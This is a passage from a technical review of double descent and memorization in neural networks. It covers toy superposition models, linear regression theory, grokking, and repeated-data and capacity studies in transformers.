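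The replication therefore confirms that a bump exists, but its height remains very uncertain. A 5,000-fold rise would suggest that the middle range is far more harmful than a one percent rise would.

### Hobbhahn's replication

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used the smaller setup that had produced similar polygons (1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99). He found the bump at datasets ten times smaller.

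Hobbhahn also found double descent in networks that differed more from the original design. One had separate weights for its two layers and a ReLU between them. Another imitated the output layer of a language model, with no ReLU and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, instead of squared error. In this second network, test accuracy was roughly a mirror image of test loss. When trained on 500 examples, the network classified all of them correctly but no new ones. Hobbhahn concluded that double descent is a fairly regular phenomenon that should occur in many settings.

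Such networks no longer store their examples as neat polygons. In the cross-entropy network, the feature directions filled a square during the transition, and the hidden vectors formed a rose. The network with the extra ReLU produced similar rectangles, which Hobbhahn traced to the random starting weights of features that had not occurred in the training data. The bump therefore also occurs without the geometry that Henighan and colleagues used to explain it.

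In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Hobbhahn followed the transition with another measure, which one of the original authors had proposed for networks whose examples share features. It asks how far a direction v can single out one example:

D*_i = max over v of (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

Hobbhahn expected high, flat curves while the model stored examples and lower, sloping curves once it stored features. The results seemed to fit, and Hobbhahn called them mild evidence for the measure. However, the values add up to the number of working hidden neurons, as Hobbhahn notes elsewhere in the post. With two hidden dimensions, they therefore average 2/T whatever the model has learned. The curve must get lower as the dataset size T grows, so only the change from flat to sloping is informative.

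Even the curve's shape must be interpreted carefully. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Hobbhahn found that the curve barely changed between the random starting weights and the end of training. A reader of the post pointed out that a shape already present at the start is not evidence of what the network learned. The calculation also requires a search for the best v, and if that search is unfinished, the curve looks meaningful but is wrong.

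### What sets the transition

Jermyn asked the authors what determines the dataset size at which models begin to generalize. They suggested that a model might run out of room for examples, for instance because weight decay keeps its weights small, or that it might need to see each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell the features apart.

Under the weight explanation, stronger weight decay should make the transition happen earlier. Jermyn trained models at several rates of weight decay, but the transition did not move. So weight decay seems to change the height of the bump but not where generalization begins.

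The alternative predicts that the transition depends on T(1 − S), the expected number of times each feature occurs in the training set. Jermyn found that models with very different sparsities began to generalize once each feature had occurred about ten times. The table gives T(1 − S) at each reported threshold. The threshold for Hobbhahn's smaller setup is inferred from the tenfold shift.

| Experiment | Sparsity | Examples at the transition | Occurrences of each feature |
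|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | 0.999 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Jermyn | 0.999 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Hobbhahn | 0.99 | about 500 | about 5 |

The rule is right to within a factor of two, but it cannot explain the fourfold difference between the first two rows, which have the same sparsity.

Hobbhahn's result also supports the rule less than it appears to. The rough comparison of stored examples with stored features predicts a transition near T = n, where n is the number of features. Hobbhahn reduced both n and the expected gap between occurrences of a feature, 1/(1 − S), by a factor of ten, so the rule and the comparison both predict a transition ten times earlier. To tell them apart, one has to vary the sparsity S while keeping n fixed.

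In wider models, Jermyn's curves for different sparsities did not line up as well. The dimensionality of the best-represented features also declined as the dataset kept growing after the model had begun to generalize. The number of occurrences does not explain that decline, and Jermyn thought that other factors might be involved.

### Repeated examples

Real datasets contain duplicates, especially the text used to train language models. Jermyn tested how repetition affects a toy model that has enough data to generalize. With 30,000 examples, the model normally stores five features as a pentagon. When one example occurred five times, that example took up one of the five corners and the model stored only four features.

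Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. When there were more than five repeated examples, the model stored five of them and no general features. An example that occurred only two or three times did not displace a feature.

The displacement follows from comparing how much each option reduces the training error. If a typical active feature contributes an amount A to the error and there are N features:

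- Storing one feature removes about A · T(1 − S), because the feature occurs in T(1 − S) examples.
- Storing one example that occurs R times removes about R · A · N(1 − S), because it contains N(1 − S) active features.

The example is worth more when R > T/N, up to a constant factor. With T = 30,000 examples and N = 10,000 features, the threshold is 3, consistent with the observation that two or three occurrences were too few and five were enough.

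Jermyn checked the rule in two setups, one with 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and one with 1,000 features at 0.99. An example counted as memorized if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1 percent. For large T/N, the line R = 0.4 T/N separated memorized from unmemorized examples fairly well. For small T/N, the models needed more repetitions than T/N. The data were noisy, perhaps because training in two dimensions is difficult.

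The sparsity cancels in this derivation, but the two setups do not test that, because inputs in both have ten active features on average. T/N is therefore always a tenth of T(1 − S), the expected number of times each feature occurs in the training set. A rule based on that count would fit equally well.

The experiment corrects the simplest version of the theory, in which a model stores either examples or features, since one model stored four features and one example. Henighan and colleagues consider this one of the experiment's main lessons, and think it could help detect when a network relies on a stored special case instead of its general mechanism. In that model, detecting this would require distinguishing the example's direction from an ordinary combination of features, which is difficult without knowing what is in superposition.

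Zhang and colleagues later proved a related result for their two-layer denoising network. If some training images are exact duplicates and the rest come from well-sampled groups, the loss has a local minimum in which some hidden units store the duplicates and the others capture the statistics of the groups. A network they trained on partly duplicated data learned both kinds of unit. Each duplicated image has its own hidden unit, so stored examples and general features can also coexist without superposition.

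### What happens in the middle range

Anthropic's researchers worried that the disorder between the two regimes might be a counterexample to the idea that networks represent linear features in superposition. They then traced much of the disorder to failed optimization, and in better-trained models they found clusters of related examples, sometimes arranged in triangles. From this, they concluded that linear features in superposition can describe the model at every dataset size. They expect such training failures to be much rarer in realistic networks, which have more hidden dimensions.

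Jermyn had already seen signs of unstable training. With 10,000 examples, some models briefly learned general features but lost them by the end of training. Others, on the verge of memorizing a repeated example, memorized it and then forgot it.

Poor training can also produce what looks like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 82 percent of the features still seemed to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few of the small batches used for training, so the model learns them slowly. Henighan and colleagues trained for far longer and without small batches, which avoids this particular problem.

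Anthropic found that the model gradually shifts from representing single examples to representing clusters, rather than passing through the disordered regime. It then switches suddenly to representing features at about 500,000 examples, where the memorizing and generalizing solutions have the same training loss.

At that size, each feature has occurred about 500 times, not ten. Jermyn's rule therefore seems to describe when ordinary training finds the generalizing solution, which can happen long before that solution has the lowest training loss.

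Apart from clusters, memorizing remains competitive up to such large training sets because the polygon has room for many examples but only about five features. With T training examples, storing K of them and ignoring the rest removes K units from the total training error, whereas storing five features perfectly removes 5T/10,000 units. These reductions are equal when T = 2,000K. At 500,000 examples, memorizing therefore matches generalizing if it removes as much error as 250 perfectly stored examples would. A training set of that size contains many groups of 250 examples with no features in common, so the construction allows such a solution in principle, though it would need very large weights.

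The correction leaves the shape of the test error curve somewhat uncertain, since Anthropic's note covers only the training loss. If perfectly trained models keep memorizing until 500,000 examples, their test error might stay high over a much wider range than in the original experiment. The finding that longer training raises the bump also supports this possibility. The bump probably isn't just a training failure, since it also appeared in the wider models, which trained more reliably.

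Chen and colleagues give another example of training that misses the best solution. They studied the ReLU output model with six features, two hidden dimensions and a limited number of samples, using Bayesian statistics to calculate which arrangements of weights the data favour. Their approximation balances fit against complexity:

F ≈ T · L + λ log T + constant

Here L is the loss of an arrangement and λ measures its complexity, and a lower F is better. A pentagon has L = 0.069 and λ = 7, while a hexagon has L = 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The simpler pentagon has the lower F when there is little data, but with more data the hexagon's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 samples, and the researchers observed it between 600 and 700 when they sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution. They never observed it during ordinary training. Each sample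 has only one active feature, so the experiment concerns how many features a model stores and has no separate regime for storing examples.

A disordered middle range can also occur without any training failure. In the Hopfield network of *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, a fixed formula sets the weights, so no optimization can fail. With fewer than about 0.138 features per neuron, the network passes through three phases as the number of stored patterns grows. It first recovers the patterns, then settles into states unrelated to either the patterns or the features, and finally recovers the features.

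*Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) finds that, beyond the point where the network begins to recover features, it can also recover patterns it never stored, provided they are built from the same features. The paper attributes this to stable mixtures of the learned features, which represent both stored and unseen patterns.

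## Whether regression theory already explains the curve

Double descent also occurs in linear regression, which has no hidden layer to store anything in superposition. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) traced the peak in linear regression's test error to three conditions that must hold together, and argued that these conditions also help explain the superposition toy model. If so, the peak is not by itself evidence for superposition, though superposition could still describe what the network stores on either side of it.

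### Three factors in one error term

Put N training inputs into the rows of a matrix X and their targets into a vector y. Linear regression looks for P parameters β that make Xβ close to y. Let β* be the parameters that would do best on new data, and let e be the residuals, the parts of the training targets that even β* misses:

y = Xβ* + e

When there are more examples than parameters, the least-squares solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Substituting for y gives β̂ = β* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, so the prediction for a new input x differs from the ideal one by x · (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe.

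The singular value decomposition makes this readable. It splits X into perpendicular directions v_r in input space. The singular value σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along v_r, and the vector u_r records how that variation is spread over the examples. The prediction error becomes

Σ_r (1/σ_r) (x · v_r) (u_r · e)

A direction contributes a large error only if the training inputs barely vary along it, the new input extends far along it, and the residuals happen to correlate with the training inputs' positions along it. The model then extrapolates using a slope that it estimated badly from a narrow range of inputs.

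When there are fewer examples than parameters, many solutions fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Its error is the same sum plus a second term for the directions that no training example contains. The second term stays finite, so the peak must come from the sum.

The first factor explains why the peak occurs at N = P. The first example always measures one direction well. Each later example partly repeats directions already seen, and only the remainder is new. When just one direction is missing, that remainder is usually tiny, so the last direction is poorly measured until further examples fill it in. For random inputs with 100 independent entries of variance 1, the smallest nonzero singular value is about 2.9 with 50 examples, 0.1 with 100, and 4.1 with 200, according to random matrix theory.

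### An example with two parameters

Suppose the ideal parameters are (1, 1), and the training inputs arrive in the order (1, 0), (1, 0.1), (0, 1) with residuals 0, 0.3 and −0.3. The targets are then 1, 1.4 and 0.7. The new input is (0, 1), and its ideal prediction is 1.

| Training examples | Smallest nonzero singular value | Fitted parameters | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
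| 2 | 0.07 | (1, 4) | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.00 | (1.16, 0.72) | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The second example makes the model worse. It differs from the first by only 0.1 in the second coordinate, so the model can fit a residual of 0.3 only by raising the second parameter from 1 to 4. In the formula, the poorly measured direction contributes 14.2 × 1.00 × 0.21, or 2.99 of the total error of 3.

In this example, the error is large only when all three factors are present. Without the residual, the two examples determine the parameters exactly and the error is zero. The error is also zero for the new input (1, 0), which hardly extends along the bad direction. If we discard the small singular value, the model ignores that direction and predicts 0.06, so the squared error is 0.88 instead of 9.

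*Double Descent Demystified*, a later version of the same work published in ICLR Blogposts, points out that the formula also yields adversarial examples without superposition. An attacker moves the input along the directions with the smallest nonzero singular values. With two training examples, adding 0.1 to the second coordinate changes the prediction by 0.4, while the ideal answer changes by 0.1.

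### Removing the factors on real data

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted linear regressions to data on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, and to one synthetic dataset. All four had a sharp peak in test error where the number of examples equalled the number of parameters. They then removed one factor at a time:

- They set all singular values below a cutoff to zero.
- They projected the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training inputs.
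- They fitted a linear model to the whole dataset and replaced every target with its prediction, so that a perfect linear fit existed.

Each change removed the peak, though the later version claims only that the first two shrink or remove it. Most of this follows from the algebra. The real datasets also show that all three conditions commonly occur together in ordinary data.

A penalty on large parameters works much like the first change. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖β‖² to the loss, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.1, the factor of 14.2 in the example falls to 0.67. This fits the finding that strong weight decay removed the bump in the toy model.

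### What the theory changes about the toy model

Henighan and colleagues had already suggested that lossy compression takes the place of label noise in their experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues give the general rule, which requires only that the best available model leave some error. That error need not be random, since it can come from a model of the wrong form or missing inputs as well as from noise. In the toy model, compression ensures that some error remains.

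They are more critical of the distinction between data-point features and generalizing features. With few examples, the regression solution uses XXᵀ, which contains the dot products between training examples. With many, it uses XᵀX, which describes how the input features vary together. They liken the first matrix to data-point features and the second to generalizing features, and note that the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. They also say that data-point features often generalize, and the later version calls the dichotomy "incorrect".

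The objection counts against a general theory that storing examples means overfitting. A regression with fewer examples than parameters predicts by comparing the new input with each training example, which can work well when new inputs resemble old ones. In the toy data, new inputs hardly resemble old ones, so stored examples are of little use.

The analogy also has a limit. For any λ > 0, the two regression formulas are the same function written in two ways:

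(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The linear model does not switch from representing examples to representing features as data is added. The toy model does, and it learns two different solutions with visibly different weights. With little data it arranges the training examples in a polygon, and with more data it arranges features in a pentagon.

### Fitting everything without overfitting

Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, derived exact formulas for the height of the curve. For large random datasets with signal variance 1 and residual variance s², the average test error of linear regression without a penalty is

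s² · N/(N − P) when N > P

(1 − N/P) + s² · P/(P − N) when N < P

The table evaluates these formulas for 100 parameters.

| Training examples | Test error, s² = 0.1 | Test error, no residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0 |

Rocks and Mehta also studied a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The number of parameters can then vary independently of the number of input features, which is not possible in linear regression. Mei and Montanari had already analysed such a model in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019). They described it as the first solvable model to capture the whole double descent curve without an artificial mismatch between model and data.

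In the random-feature network, the peak occurs where the number of trained parameters equals the number of examples. Past the peak, both bias and variance fall. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets, and variance is the error that depends on the particular training set. In plain linear regression, bias instead rises past the peak.

Rocks and Mehta conclude that fitting the training data exactly is distinct from overfitting, so a model can memorize its whole training set and still predict well. An exact fit requires enough independent directions to account for all the targets, whereas overfitting comes from directions that the training data samples poorly. In their linear simulations, the spread of the training data along the worst-sampled direction was 0.7 times that of the test data when examples outnumbered features, 0.006 times at the threshold,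 and 1.9 times when features outnumbered examples.

They also tested whether overfitting requires label noise. A linear model trained at the threshold on noiseless linear data learned the right relationship. When the true function was a hyperbolic tangent, the model overfitted even without noise, because it treated the part of the signal it could not express as if it were noise. This is the closest regression analogue to the toy model's compression error.

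### Does the toy model's peak fall in the right place?

Whether regression theory already explains the curve depends on which quantities one counts. The toy model has 10,000 inputs and 30,000 parameters (two weights and a bias for each feature). Each training example supplies 10,000 target values, about ten of which are nonzero.

| Quantities that match at the peak | Predicted number of examples |
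|---|---|
| Examples and input features | 10,000 |
| Parameters and all target values | 3 |
| Parameters and nonzero target values | 3,000 |

Henighan and colleagues found the disordered range between about 700 and 5,000 examples, and Jermyn's replication found it between 100 and 20,000. The first count is too high for the original experiment but falls within the replication's range. The second is far too low for both because the ReLU turns any readout that is not positive into zero, so a target of zero does not require an exact readout.

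The third count assumes that those zeros don't constrain the parameters, and it predicts a peak inside both ranges. The peak comes when each feature has three active examples, one for each of its three parameters. For m hidden dimensions, this means T(1 − S) = m + 1, which depends on sparsity in the same way as Jermyn's rule of about ten occurrences per feature. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because the ranges are wide and the zeros do constrain the parameters. A better test would be to widen the model. With four hidden dimensions instead of two, the peak should move from 3,000 examples to about 5,000.

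Other models also peak away from one parameter per training example. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) places the peak of a random-feature denoising model where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of noisy copies of each. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical network, trained as a classifier, that peaked at 6.4 parameters per example, although the peak for binary classification should be at 1/2 in the limit of large networks and datasets. The paper attributes the shift to the network's small size and restrictions on its parameters. Learning the features also moves the peak. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), the peak is near d² training prompts for a model that learns its features and near D² for one with fixed features, where D is much larger than d.

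A more serious mismatch is the location of the peak. In regression, it occurs where an exact fit is only just possible, but the toy models probably stop recalling their examples exactly soon after 30 examples, long before the test error rises. Regression theory therefore explains why a bump can occur without label noise and why weight decay lowers it, but it does not yet predict where this bump occurs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) similarly says of the wider field that theorists can characterize the peak rigorously in linear, random-feature and kernel models, but that a complete theory "remains elusive".

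The superposition account predicts things that regression theory leaves out. It gives each of T stored examples a dimensionality of 2/T, and it explains why five repetitions of one example can displace a whole feature. In a regression, repeating an example only increases its weight in the loss, which changes nothing if the model already fits that example exactly.

Schaeffer and colleagues report no ablations on the toy model, but their third ablation would be easy to adapt into a direct test of the regression account. An experimenter could use the outputs of a fixed toy model with two hidden dimensions as the training targets for a second model of the same size. A perfect solution would then exist, so the bump should disappear if residuals cause it. If a bump remained, the cause would have to be the switch between kinds of feature or the difficulty of training.

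### Competing circuits

A third group of explanations concerns the order in which a network learns things. These explanations came from research on grokking, in which a network first fits its training data perfectly while performing at chance on new data, and generalizes only much later in training.

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) describes training as a competition between patterns that a network learns at different speeds. A rule of thumb develops quickly and generalizes well, memorization develops a little later and generalizes badly, and a第三 pattern develops slowly, generalizes well and eventually dominates. In the paper's mathematical model, changing only how many examples the first and last patterns can classify turns double descent into grokking. The model has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce both curves, so its fit is weak evidence.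 But Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur as network size increases, not only as training continues, and they observed this in transformers trained on division modulo 97.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the prediction more specific in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They consider a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Larger networks can memorize more examples, but they also need fewer examples before the generalizing circuit becomes the more efficient of the two. With little data, networks of increasing size should therefore first generalize partially because they cannot memorize everything, then memorize everything and stop generalizing, and finally generalize again. With enough data, they should skip the middle stage.

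In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113 with 2,600 examples, validation accuracy fell to zero at hidden sizes between 24 and 40, then partly recovered. With 3,000 examples it only dipped, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily with size. Squaring the sum, which made the task harder, brought back the fall to zero at 3,000 examples. The labels contain no noise, and a large enough network can represent the rule exactly. Linear regression has no peak under those conditions, so the competition account explains a result here that the three factors do not.

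*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) estimated that its small transformers can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing half of all the divisions modulo 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. But networks with capacity well above the size of their dataset generalized immediately. Delayed generalization began at roughly the model size where memorizing random labels became as fast as learning division, though the two sizes differed by a systematic offset. The speed of learning therefore matters as well as capacity, as Davies and colleagues had proposed.

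Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested whether one circuit replaces the other. They trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with some labels randomly changed, and observed double descent with several optimizers and activation functions. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, because a known solution to modular addition uses one frequency per neuron. Even when 80 percent of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered new problems almost perfectly, while the discarded frequencies mainly fitted the wrong labels.

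These networks had learned the rule while memorizing the exceptions, but the memorization hid the rule in their output. Separating the memorizing neurons from the generalizing ones recovered much less of the rule than filtering by frequency did, so memorization and generalization share neurons. This is compatible with superposition but does not establish it.

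## Memorization and double descent in transformers

Researchers can decompose the weights of a two-layer network and examine which components implement the rule and which store the exceptions. This is much harder in language models, so the first evidence on whether they behave like the toy model came from their loss.

### Text that models see many times

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90 percent of these tokens appeared only once, and the other 10 percent came from a small set of texts repeated many times. The researchers kept that share fixed and varied the size of the set, so a smaller set was repeated more often. They measured test loss on text that contained none of the repeated material. Four of the researchers later worked on the toy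 model of memorization.

Test loss peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions, while a few or very many repetitions did little harm. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating a set equal to 0.1 percent of the training tokens about 100 times. The abstract compares the damaged model to one with 400 million parameters, but in the detailed results its loss is close to that of a model with 340 million. The repetition was therefore at least as harmful as halving the model's size, although 90 percent of the training tokens were not repeated.

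The same pattern appeared as models grew. With 1,220 repetitions, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, whereas a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. The pattern also appeared during training. When 90 percent of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again. When 50 percent were repeats, a long plateau replaced the rise. The peaks and plateaus came as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, when the model had nearly finished memorizing it.

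Hernandez and colleagues explain the size of the damage with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of 0. If memorizing the repeated tenth costs the model half its effective size, its training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still slightly better than 2.0. Memorizing pays even at that price.

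If we assume that loss falls as a power of model size, the same figures give the largest reduction in effective model size that the benefit of memorization can offset at other levels of repetition. With 10 percent repeated tokens, the benefit and the damage balance when the model performs like one with about 370 million parameters, which lies between the two reported figures. With 3 percent, the benefit can offset a reduction of a fifth, and the largest observed reduction was 15 percent. With 50 percent, it could offset a reduction of more than a hundredfold, but the reported reduction was only tenfold. The trade-off therefore seems to limit the damage without always determining it.

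### Damage to copying

Repeated training data harmed some abilities more than others. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving each model the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row, which makes the later copies easy to predict. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, the worst-affected models copied only as well as models a third their size, even though their overall test loss was barely worse.

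Transformers copy largely with induction heads. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The researchers scored how strongly the heads attended to the right earlier position. By this score, 3 percent repetition reduced the models' effective size by 32 percent on average. The damage also showed in single words. At the last three appearances of "Potters", a normal one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4 percent.

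In one two-layer model, a head with a simpler function seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. The researchers also checked whether induction heads had become less active or whether other heads were interfering with them, but found no clear evidence of either. Whether heads interfere matters for the superposition explanation, which predicts interference.

When the researchers went on to train a damaged model on Python code, it soon forgot most of the repeated text, but the harm persisted. The model did worse on Python than one that had started from random weights. For several billion tokens it also stayed well behind a model first trained on unique text, though it eventually caught up with that one. If memorized text had only taken up space, forgetting it should have helped sooner. The slow recovery suggests that memorization had changed the model's general-purpose mechanisms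 and that training had to rebuild them.

These results resemble those from the toy model, in which an example repeated five times took the place of a whole feature. In both cases the harm is greatest in a middle range, where the model can still memorize the material but needs much of its capacity to do so. In the toy model, however, the experimenters could see the stored example as a direction in the hidden space. Hernandez and colleagues looked at losses and attention heads and did not search for data-point features. They left for future work how many parameters memorization uses and whether it competes with induction heads for space.

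### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues later measured how much a transformer can memorize. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives a string the probability 2⁻¹⁰⁴, encoding the string using the model takes 104 bits, so the model has memorized the other 600.

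As the dataset grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Unlimited precision would allow unlimited storage in the toy model's polygon, but transformers trained in the usual way evidently make little use of extra precision.

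Double descent began where the information in the dataset exceeded this capacity. On random strings, the second descent can only return test loss to that of uniform guessing, much as the toy model's error on new inputs never fell far below that of outputting zeros. The experiment on real text is more informative. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages, after carefully removing duplicates, and test loss again rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell beyond it. They suggest, as "one theory", that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which produces generalization.

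That theory resembles the proposed switch from data-point features to generalizing features. But the measurements support neither separate nor shared directions, because they depend only on the model's output probabilities. They also agree well with regression theory, which predicts a peak where the model can only just fit the training data exactly.

Predictions based on the capacity figure are uncertain, as the toy model shows. The toy model has 30,000 parameters, and specifying which of the 10,000 features are active in an example takes about 114 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model would be full at around 950 examples, within the original disordered range of 700 to 5,000. But Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels, which would fill the toy model at about 200 examples. Both constants come from networks with a different architecture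 and loss, so neither is much help in predicting where the toy model's peak should be.

The capacity figure is more useful for checking the explanation of the repeated-text experiment. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks where memorization uses a large fraction of the model's capacity. The table gives estimates of that fraction for their 800-million-parameter model, assuming 2.9 bits per token (the loss of 2.0 nats) and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter.

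| Repetitions | Different repeated tokens | Bits needed to memorize them | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 100% |
| 100 | 100 million | 290 million | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 29 million | 1% |

At the observed peak of about 100 repetitions, the repeated text should fill only a tenth of the model. Losing a tenth of the parameters would raise the loss from 2.0 to about 2.03, a much smaller increase than the one observed.

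Perhaps the model stored the text inefficiently because 100 repetitions were too few. Song and Ye found that memorization time rises exponentially with the share of capacity a dataset needs. By their fit, a dataset that takes up a tenth of the capacity needs about 37 passes, and one that takes up half needs about 3,100. Training can therefore end long before the model's capacity is full. Alternatively, the stored text may interfere with predictions on new text, as in the toy model, where partly activated memories can produce large errors. Test loss alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

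Capacity may also explain why ordinary language models rarely show double descent across their whole training set. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token, so the dataset far exceeds its capacity. Only a heavily repeated part of the data is small enough to produce a peak.

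### Weights that memorized text depends on

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) uses the curvature of the loss to look for memorization inside a model. Curvature measures how sharply the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights destroy the exact match. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many examples reverses this pattern.

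Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, and the loss on each has a curvature of 100 along a direction that matters only to that passage. Suppose also that a general mechanism uses another direction, along which the loss on every passage has a curvature of 1. When the loss is averaged over all the passages, its curvature is 0.1 along each memorization direction and 1 along the shared direction. Directions used for memorization should therefore be among the flattest in the average loss.

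The researchers estimated average curvature for weight matrices in the transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately. For each matrix they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back, and calculated the eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. Each pair of eigenvectors, u_i for the gradients and v_j for the activations, defines one component of the weights:

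component u_i v_jᵀ, with estimated curvature λ_i μ_j

Here λ_i and μ_j are the corresponding eigenvalues. In three of the 32 layers of the open language model OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept just enough of the most curved components to account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9 percent of a set of memorized passages, generating the next 48 tokens exactly from a 64-token prompt. After the edit, it reproduced 3.4 percent. Exact recall of historical quotations fell to 16.1 percent, although the researchers had not used the quotations to tune the edit. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

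The deleted components did more than store passages. The edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions answered from memory and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may rely on memorized sums or on precise mechanisms that few inputs use. The components for either would look flat when averaged over inputs, which may be why the edit removed them.

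This is the closest result to the toy model's separate directions. The argument requires different passages to depend on different directions in the weights, but Merullo and colleagues deleted the components in bulk without matching any of them to a passage, and they describe memorization as probably highly distributed. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded only 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, so these directions were not exclusive to memorized text. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest singular values of the weights without measuring curvature, worked about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model.

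Even if each passage had its own direction in the weights, that would not imply superposition. A weight matrix has as many of these components as it has entries, which is millions in a model of this size, so many passages could use different components without overlap. Data-point features, by contrast, are directions in the much smaller space of activations, where a shortage of dimensions is plausible.

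### Rare and repeated passages

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined how memories form during training and found evidence for both separate and shared parts. The study used the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Its sample included 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data and 32 that occurred at most five times. It also included two control groups of the same size and similar frequency, made up of passages the final model could not recite.

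At many points in training, they calculated how a training step on one passage would change the weights, then took the cosine between that change and the direction that would reduce the loss on the same passage. In the billion-parameter model, the cosine was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for the rare ones, and about 0.18 for the controls. Steps on memorized passages were thus more closely aligned with the direction that would reduce the loss on those passages than steps on controls were.

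Eichin and colleagues also compared each passage with training steps on other text. Those steps tended to raise the loss on the frequent memorized passages, so the model kept forgetting and relearning them. For the rare memorized passages, the cosine was close to zero. They conclude that the model stores rare passages in directions that training on other text barely changes, so it can memorize them from a few occurrences.

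This resembles the toy model, where examples without common features can be stored with little interference. But the controls weaken the argument because their cosines were also close to zero. Directions in a space of a billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. Low interference from other training may help the model retain a rare passage, but it does not explain why the model memorized that passage and not another.

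Other results in the same study suggest that memorized passages rely on a shared mechanism. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters by their contribution to learning the memorized passages and set a tiny fraction of them to zero. The model could then reproduce almost none of the passages, while its loss on the controls rose by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head had the same effect. The head probably helps retrieve text that remains elsewhere in the weights, since one head is unlikely to contain dozens of unrelated passages.

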